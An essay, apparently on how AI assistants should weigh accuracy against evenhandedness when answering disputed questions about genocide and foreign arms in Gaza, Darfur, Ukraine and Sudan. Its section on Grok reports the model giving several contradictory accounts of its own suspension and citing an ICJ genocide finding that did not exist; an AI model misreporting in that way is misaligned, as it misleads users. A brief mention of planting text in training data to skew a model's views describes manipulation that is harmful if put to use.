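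An assistant is using two standards if it says "genocide" flatly about Darfur but "a contested allegation" about Gaza, or the reverse. UN investigators have made serious findings on both, and the Court has ruled on neither. The RSF has fewer defenders abroad than Israel, but that has little bearing on the evidence. To be accurate, an assistant has to be somewhat more tentative about alleging genocide by Russia in Ukraine than about Gaza or El-Fasher, however much a user sympathises with Ukraine.

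### Wikipedia's argument with its founder

Wikipedia's editors have fought over the same question, and the result reaches AI assistants, which take much of their information from the site. In July 2024 the editors renamed an article about "allegations of genocide" to "Gaza genocide". Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the article's first sentence described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attributing the claim to anyone.

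On 2 November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote on the discussion page of its "Gaza genocide" article that the article fell short of the site's standards and needed "immediate attention". He wanted it to open by saying that governments, charities and legal bodies had "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide, according to Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias*. He also said that neutrality is "non-negotiable" and that editors can't vote to override it, Israel National News (2025) reports. An editor had already locked the page on 28 October after earlier disputes, according to a correction to Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the 'Gaza genocide' page?* (2025). Some news outlets wrongly reported that Wales had locked it.

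Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires an article to represent all the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, which Wikipedia calls due weight. This depends on the published sources, not on what the public or the editors believe, so an article on the shape of the Earth need not give the flat-Earth view half the space. Under the policy, editors also should not state seriously contested claims as facts or present facts as opinions.

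Each side could therefore cite the policy. Wales said the claim was highly contested. Editors replied that they had settled the wording after long discussion of the sources, and that objections from governments should not outweigh the work of UN investigators and genocide scholars. Wales's role as a founder gave him no power to overrule them, and a year later the article still opened by stating the genocide as fact.

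The editors had the better argument about weight. Wales's sentence would have given a UN inquiry and a foreign ministry's press release equal weight, and readers couldn't have told which view had more support among people who had studied the evidence. But due weight determines how much space a view gets, not whether an article may state it as fact. With the Court still to rule and legal specialists still disagreeing about intent, Wales had good grounds for wanting the claim attributed. An opening that named the UN commission and the scholars first, then Israel's denial and the pending case, would have answered both complaints.

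An assistant that retrieves the article should go to the sources behind its first sentence and count each of them once. Volunteers wrote that sentence after reading work by the commission, the scholars and the human rights groups, so it is not an additional finding of genocide.

### Grok's suspension

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account. When the account came back, Grok posted that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It cited the ICJ, UN experts and Amnesty International in support. In other replies, it gave the cause as a technical fault or X's rules on hateful conduct. Elon Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason for it.

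Musk had an interest in denying censorship, but he was right that Grok's account of its own suspension was poor evidence. A language model doesn't have access to a company's decisions unless someone gives it that information, and Grok gave several explanations that could not all be true. X never published a full explanation, so nobody outside the company can say whether the genocide posts caused the suspension.

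A simpler flaw in the posts was that the ICJ had made no finding of genocide for Grok to cite. After the suspension, Grok reportedly told users that war crimes were likely but that genocide was not proven. That answer was more cautious and closer to the legal position, but an assistant that changes its answer within days, without new evidence, gives users little reason to trust either version.

### Three ways to answer "Is it genocide?"

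An assistant asked whether something is genocide could give a clear yes or no. For Myanmar, the right answer is "yes, the ICJ ruled so in November 2026", with a mention of the narrow vote. For Gaza, a yes or no would hide the fact that the Court has yet to rule and that specialists disagree about intent. OpenAI's rule that a model should condemn genocide doesn't help here, because the user is asking whether this is genocide.

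Listing opinions avoids that mistake but creates false balance whenever one side has investigated and the other has only issued a denial. "Some experts and governments call it genocide, while others disagree" would have been true of Gaza in November 2023 and is still true, but it leaves out the UN inquiry that has reported since.

The third way is to report who has found what, and under which standard. For Gaza, in December 2026, that might be:

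A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, and Amnesty International and many genocide scholars agree. Israel, the United States and some legal scholars reject the charge. No court has ruled on it, and the International Court of Justice, which is considering a case, is unlikely to hold hearings before late 2029. The main dispute is over whether Israel intended to destroy Palestinians in Gaza as a group or to defeat Hamas regardless of the harm to civilians.

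The order in which an assistant presents these facts matters a little. Opening with "no court has ruled" makes the commission's finding sound weak, and mentioning the Court only at the end of a long answer makes the question sound settled. An assistant should use the same order for Gaza and Darfur.

Some users will find such an answer evasive, particularly if they have lost relatives. Moral clarity, in Lowery's sense, requires the assistant to state plainly what the evidence has settled, but not to go beyond it. An assistant can say that Israeli forces have killed tens of thousands of people in Gaza, many of them children, and that Hamas murdered civilians and took hostages, without waiting for a court ruling.

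Refusing to use the word "genocide" until a court has ruled can also be a way of avoiding the truth. In the spring of 1994, American officials would say only that "acts of genocide" might have occurred in Rwanda, partly because they feared that calling the killings genocide would oblige them to act. Hundreds of thousands of Tutsi were already dead, killers at roadblocks were using identity cards to find more, and a radio station was urging people to exterminate them. Rwanda's own courts did not convict anyone of genocide until more than two years later, and no international court did so until 1998. An assistant asked in June 1994 whether this was genocide should have said yes, because the radio broadcasts made the intent clear and no other explanation fitted. A state's duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention doesn't depend on a verdict either. The ICJ held in 2007 that the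 duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk.

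## How to weigh evenhandedness against accuracy

Evidence about a war is rarely as clear as it was in Rwanda by June 1994, so an assistant has to decide how strong the evidence must be before dropping the word "probably". It can err by stating something false or by hedging about something true.

### How sure is sure enough?

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing between these two risks. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence so far. Let Cw be the cost of stating the claim outright if it is false, and Ch the cost of hedging if it is true. Stating the claim does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Hedging does harm only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is p × Ch. Stating the claim is the better choice when it has the lower expected cost, which is when:

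p > Cw / (Cw + Ch)

Suppose that wrongly blaming an army for shelling a market is nine times as bad as hedging about an army that did it. Then Cw is 9, Ch is 1, and the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The assistant should name the army only if it is more than 90% likely to be responsible. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the assistant should state anything that is more likely than not.

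Courts make a similar choice. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Civil courts generally treat a mistake against either party as equally bad, so they require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

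The weight given to a mistake should depend on the kind of mistake, not on which government is accused. An assistant that set Cw at 9 for accusations against Israel and at 1 for accusations against Hamas would demand 90% certainty for the first and 50% for the second, and the reverse would be just as unfair. But the weight can differ between kinds of claim. Naming a village as the home of informers could get people killed, so it needs much stronger evidence than naming the type of missile that hit a warehouse.

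The rule is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these harms for a war, and they fall on different people. A false accusation harms the accused and perhaps civilians who suffer reprisals, while needless hedging harms the user and the victims whose deaths it leaves in doubt. Analysts must also estimate p, and two careful analysts might put the same claim at 0.85 and 0.95, on opposite sides of the threshold.

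The rule also leaves out the answer that is often best, which is to say how likely the claim is. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the square of the gap between the forecaster's stated confidence and what happened, counting 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a claim about a war is 80% likely to be true. On Brier's scale, where lower is better, the expected scores are:

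| What the assistant conveys | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly true" | 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² | 0.20 |
| "80% likely" | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² | 0.16 |
| "It could be either" | 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |

Under Brier's score, the honest estimate does best, and pretending that the evidence is evenly split does worse than overclaiming. The score penalizes errors in both directions equally, so it doesn't measure how much worse a false accusation is than the opposite error. A threshold is still useful for deciding when to drop "probably", since "Russia probably invaded Ukraine" would also mislead people.

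### Disputes that cost nothing to create

Many assistants seem to follow a crude rule of hedging whenever a government disputes a claim. A government can trigger the hedge with one press statement. An army will deny shelling a market whether or not it did, so the assistant will hedge either way, and readers won't learn anything about who fired. The rule also benefits the guilty side more, because a clear answer would have helped an innocent side.

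In a 1969 memo, an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." Tobacco companies only needed to keep the safety of cigarettes looking like an open question, without proving that cigarettes were safe. Samokhodskyi similarly writes that assistants that treat documented facts as perspectives "manufacture doubt where evidence is clear". An assistant can create this doubt without intending to help the government that benefits.

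A rule based on independent evidence is harder to exploit. Under such a rule, Russia could make Bucha look like an open question only by discrediting the satellite images, the soldiers' phone calls and the witnesses, which are independent of one another. Repeating the denial on a hundred websites would not help, because copies add no evidence. But if a denial includes evidence, investigators can check that evidence, and it may change the conclusion.

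The same rule protects governments from false accusations. An assistant that treated a claim as settled because officials kept repeating it would be as easy to manipulate as one that hedged after every denial. Sudan's government has an obvious interest in blaming its enemy's success on foreign weapons, so how often it makes the accusation shouldn't affect the assistant's answer.

A government can still interfere with a rule based on evidence, most easily by keeping investigators out. The chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Sudan told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that all the warring parties were intimidating witnesses, journalists and lawyers, according to the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026). An assistant can report who is obstructing an inquiry, but it shouldn't treat obstruction as proof of a particular crime, or cooperation as proof of innocence. Africanews'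 *Transnational network fuelling war in Sudan, UN report claims* (2026) reports that the Emirates cooperated with the mission while neither Sudan's army nor the RSF did, but that alone didn't oblige the mission to clear the Emirates or doubt their accuser.

### Could both sides approve the same answer?

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025), a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a definition of neutrality that does not depend on anyone deciding who is right. Under this definition, called "maximum equal approval", researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a controversy and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others, rather than whether it is the answer they wanted. The most neutral answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible.

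Stray considers two simpler definitions of neutrality and rejects both. A company could train an assistant never to change anyone's opinion, but it would have to hide good evidence from people who ought to change their minds, or lie to them. A company could also require only that every statement be true, but an assistant can still mislead people by choosing which facts to include. Equal approval tests whether each side recognises itself in the answer. Stray bases it on the equal dignity of people who disagree, and doesn't claim that their views have equal merit.

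To illustrate the idea, Stray had a small model from Meta answer whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer concluded that it wasn't, another that it might be, and a third listed arguments on both sides. Stray thinks the third is probably the right default, though he admits that even the best answer might win approval from only 20% of each side. But the third answer ended by wrongly claiming that "genocide" is not a standard term in international law. Stray chose the answer for its structure, and a better model would probably not have made this mistake. Still, a survey about fair representation could easily miss such an error.

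Sudan is a harder test because the parties dispute each other's factual claims. Sudan's government accuses the Emirates of arming the RSF, and the Emirates denies it. The government also objects to being treated as equivalent to the RSF, the Sudanese news site Dabanga reported in an article on allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). But the UN mission has found that both forces may have committed war crimes. The following invented approval rates show what could happen.

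| Answer about foreign weapons | Army supporters who approve | RSF supporters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Accuses the Emirates and omits its denial | 75% | 5% |
| Gives the evidence against the Emirates, then its denial | 60% | 25% |
| Says that each side accuses the other of using foreign weapons | 35% | 35% |

Under Stray's definition, the assistant would choose the last answer, which is the least informative. He expects that if people on both sides value accuracy, the answer they equally approve will also be rigorous. That may hold for an argument about taxes, but in a war people can care deeply about accuracy and still believe opposite accounts of who supplied the drones. Each side's supporters can also refuse to approve any answer that mentions inconvenient evidence, which pushes the assistant toward a vaguer one.

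Stray acknowledges a related weakness, that an adversary could make a view look more widely held than it is, perhaps by planting text in a model's training data. It is also unclear whom to survey. Many Sudanese want neither force to rule them, and researchers can't run a reliable poll in El-Fasher.

Another of Stray's examples is which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. He cites research in which models answered differently in Armenian and Azerbaijani, and asks what single answer everyone should get. Other countries have long recognised the region as part of Azerbaijan, and Armenia's own prime minister said in 2023 that it was, shortly before Azerbaijan retook it and about 100,000 ethnic Armenians fled. An answer that included all of this might win little approval from Armenians, but it would be accurate and wouldn't imply that the flight was acceptable.

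Stray's test is still useful once evidence has settled the facts. An Emirati diplomat should be able to agree that an assistant's summary of the Emirates' denial matches what the government says, even while objecting to the conclusion. The test also suits questions that evidence can't settle, such as whether mediators should offer the RSF's leaders a share of power.

### How an assistant differs from a newspaper

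An assistant with hundreds of millions of users doesn't need a higher threshold than a newspaper, because its mistakes and its hedges both reach more people. If ten million users ask the same question, both harms in the rule grow ten-million-fold and the threshold stays the same. The larger audience is, however, a reason to spend more on checking the answer. A company could afford to have researchers work for weeks on who attacked a particular hospital if millions of people were going to ask about it.

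An assistant's mistakes are harder to find because its conversations are private. When a newspaper wrongly accuses an army, the army and rival reporters can read the article and object. An assistant makes the accusation to one person at a time, in words that may change with the next user. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing dated, sourced reference answers to the questions people most often ask about a war, so that outsiders could challenge them. An assistant also has no reporters to send back to the scene, so it can't be more certain than its sources justify.

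Conversation may also make an assistant more persuasive than an article. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this on 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular position.

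Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained.

Supplying many facts and pieces of evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the models that made the most factual claims also tended to be less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, and 78% when told to use another strategy.

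Samokhodskyi's summary of the study, that chatbots persuade best "when using inaccurate information", is not quite what it found. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and true ones might have worked just as well.

The study measured political opinions, not beliefs about who fired a missile, and its models were set up to persuade. People who ask an assistant about a war usually want information, and most companies don't tell their assistants to persuade users. But in an experiment that Stray describes, models discussed the 2024 American election and gave their own views without instructions to persuade, and support for Joe Biden still rose by up to two percentage points.

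Because AI assistants can be persuasive, they have reason to make fewer claims and check each one. A reply with 25 claims about an air strike may convince a user more than a reply with four, even if a third of the 25 are wrong. Persuasiveness alone is not a reason to hedge, since an assistant can also convince someone that investigators are divided over Bucha when they are not.

### Who decides, and what if they are wrong?

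Critics can reasonably object that nobody gave AI companies the authority to declare a question settled. But the companies can't avoid the decision, because hedging on every question is also a judgement about what the evidence supports. They also have their own interests. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, whose assistants answer questions about the Emirates' role in Sudan. There is no evidence that this has changed any answer, but users shouldn't have to trust that it hasn't.

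Samokhodskyi wants governments to fund independent audits and to press AI developers about false balance, with agreed reference points for what counts as established. The funding is a good idea if auditors are free to publish findings that embarrass their funders. Governments shouldn't choose the reference points, since many of them are fighting these wars or arming one side. A company could instead publish its criteria, name the evidence behind each finding, and let anyone, including the Russian and Iranian governments, submit evidence against it. People would still disagree with some findings, but they could say which piece of evidence they rejected.

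Iraq's supposed weapons are the best-known warning against trusting an official consensus. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. British intelligence agreed, and some governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had kept something. Iraq had also failed to account for weapons material that it claimed to have destroyed. An assistant that decided by counting official opinions would have wrongly stated in early 2003 that Iraq had banned weapons.

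An assistant that looked for first-hand evidence would have been less sure. Much of the American case on biological weapons relied on one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was handling and the Americans hadn't been allowed to question. UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003, some at sites Western intelligence had suggested, and found no stockpiles. In March, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

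The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the inspections mattered. Suppose someone thought in the autumn of 2002 that there was an 80% chance that Iraq had stockpiles, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the inspectors had a 40% chance of missing the stockpiles if they existed, and were certain to find none if they didn't. Finding none multiplies the odds by 0.4, which lowers them to 1.6 to 1, or about 62%.

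An assistant with a threshold of 0.5 would have stated the claim both before and after the inspections, while one with a threshold of 0.9 would not have stated it either time. This is a good reason to set a high threshold for claims that governments use to justify a war. The objection still has force, because a careful assistant would have told users that Iraq might well have such weapons. The rule makes confident errors less common and gives the assistant a reason to change its answer when inspectors report, but it can't guarantee a correct answer when most of the evidence is secret or mistaken.

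Distrusting every official claim would not be safer. In early 2022 the American and British governments warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Many people remembered Iraq and doubted them, but the warning was right. Outsiders could partly check the warning against commercial satellite images of Russian troops and field hospitals near the border.

There is also the practical objection that people who dislike an assistant's findings may stop using it. A supporter of the Russian invasion who leaves ChatGPT for Alice will probably end up worse informed. Samokhodskyi makes a related point about Belarus, where Western companies restrict access to their assistants and leave the market to Yandex and DeepSeek. Americans also tended to trust models more when the models sounded neutral, at least on questions about values.

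This is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify a false answer. An assistant that keeps its Russian users by telling them that accounts of Bucha differ has not informed them about Bucha. It can keep more of them by being courteous, describing their government's position accurately and showing the evidence before drawing the conclusion. People sometimes listen to arguments they initially reject. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination of methods would move people who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points. That was in a paid survey, though, and nearly a third of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate. The estimate is evidence that people can change their minds, but it doesn't show how an assistant should persuade them.

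### Is the United Arab Emirates arming the Rapid Support Forces?

Sudan's war is a good test of these ideas because the evidence is substantial but incomplete, and the accused government, the United Arab Emirates, flatly denies the charge. An answer has to separate what investigators found, what the Emirates replies, how sure anyone can be, and what is morally right or wrong.

The published evidence goes back to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (UN Security Council, 2024), which described new RSF supply lines through Chad, Libya and South Sudan. The panel couldn't enter Darfur, so it interviewed people elsewhere or by telephone and compared their accounts with documents, photographs and satellite images. Several sources in the region reported that cargo planes were unloading weapons at Amdjarass airport in Chad several times a week. The panel called the allegations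 of Emirati support "credible", though some of its sources were local armed groups that may have had reasons to accuse the Emirates.

The Emirates told the panel that its flights carried humanitarian aid. It detailed the cargo, acknowledged 122 flights and invited the panel to visit a field hospital it had built in Amdjarass, according to Sudan War Monitor's *Full Text*. This was better than a bare denial because outsiders could check parts of it. Flight researchers doubted that one hospital needed so many planes, but neither the hospital nor the number of flights shows whether any planes carried weapons.

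The New Arab's *UAE accused of fuelling Sudan war* reports that UN experts later tracked 24 heavy cargo planes to Amdjarass in 2024. The panel's next report left out that evidence and apparently mapped the supply routes without naming the source of the weapons, according to Sudan Tribune. An assistant could mention the flights as a lead, but shouldn't present them as a published UN finding.

Keath and Price (2025), in *The role outside powers are playing in Sudan's continued, brutal war*, quote an unnamed American official on two American intelligence reports from September 2025. The reports found that the Emirates had increased its deliveries to the RSF, including Chinese drones, heavy machine guns, mortars and artillery. The Emirates is a close American ally, so Washington had little reason to invent this. But the reports are classified, and nobody outside the government can examine them.

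In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a network had supplied the RSF with weapons, drones and foreign personnel. It linked the network to "individuals and entities" in the Emirates, Chad, Libya and Somalia. The mission also estimated that as many as 2,000 foreign soldiers and contractors had been involved, many of them Colombian, according to JURIST's *UN Fact-Finding Mission warns foreign support is fueling Sudan's war* (2026). An assistant that said "the UN found that the Emirates armed the RSF" would overstate the finding, because people and companies in a country are not the same as its government.

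An assistant could also misattribute the finding. *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan* (Mcneil, 2026) credited the summary to the UN's human rights chief, while the Africanews version credited the independent mission. Both are copies of one Associated Press story, so they count as one source.

Human Rights Watch has come closer to implicating the state. Its *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026) presented evidence that an Abu Dhabi security company with links to the ruling family appeared to have hired Colombians who fought beside the RSF. The organisation went further on 7 December in a release on allAfrica, *Sudan* (2026), concluding that Emirati authorities had trained and instructed Colombian fighters and at times RSF fighters. It had interviewed 11 former RSF officers. Ten had defected to Sudan's army and so had a motive to blame the Emirates. Seven Colombians had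 no such allegiance, and some also described training by apparent Emirati officers. This is evidence of military support, but not direct evidence of arms deliveries.

The American reports, the panel's local sources and the former fighters' accounts rest on information gathered in different ways, so together they are stronger evidence than several articles about one of them would be. They make it close to certain that people and companies in the Emirates helped supply the RSF with weapons, and very likely, but a little less certain, that the Emirati government arranged or approved it.

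The same method supports a less certain answer about Egypt, which is accused of arming Sudan's army. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks some fighter jets probably came from Egypt, but Egypt denies providing arms. The UN mission describes its work on the army's foreign backers as preliminary. An assistant should therefore say "possibly" or "probably" about Egypt, depending on the weapons in question, and change its answer if the mission reports more.

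The moral question is simpler than it looks because the Emirates doesn't defend arming the RSF. *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* (Ata, 2026) reports that the country condemns abuses by both forces and wants all outside military support to end. It disagrees with its accusers about the facts. There is more disagreement about how other governments should respond. An adviser to Sudan's government has criticised Britain for licensing military exports to the Emirates, as the state news agency reported on allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). An assistant can describe that argument without endorsing it.

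A full answer might read as follows. A user in a hurry could stop after the first paragraph without being misled.

> As of 7 December 2026, the United Arab Emirates has very probably armed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), though it denies this and no court has ruled on whether it is true. In January 2024 a UN panel found that allegations of weapons reaching the RSF on cargo flights through Chad were credible. In November 2025 an unnamed US official said American intelligence had found that the Emirates was sending drones, machine guns and artillery. In September 2026 UN investigators linked people and companies in the Emirates to a network that supplied the RSF with weapons and foreign fighters. Human Rights Watch has since reported that Emirati authorities trained RSF fighters. Most of its RSF witnesses had defected to Sudan's army, which is fighting the RSF, but Colombian fighters also described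 training by apparent Emirati officers. The Emirates says it has given no weapons to any side since the war began in April 2023, and that its flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a field hospital. The RSF almost certainly received weapons through people and companies in the Emirates. The government's role is slightly less certain, because the American evidence is secret and the UN investigators did not say that the state itself supplied the weapons. Cargo records or captured weapons with traceable serial numbers could strengthen or weaken the case. Egypt and other countries are accused of arming Sudan's army, and UN investigators have only begun to examine that support. The RSF has massacred civilians, and it is wrong for anyone to knowingly arm a force that does this. Sending weapons to Darfur also breaks a UN embargo. People disagree about how other governments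 should respond, for example whether to impose sanctions on the Emirates or stop selling it weapons.
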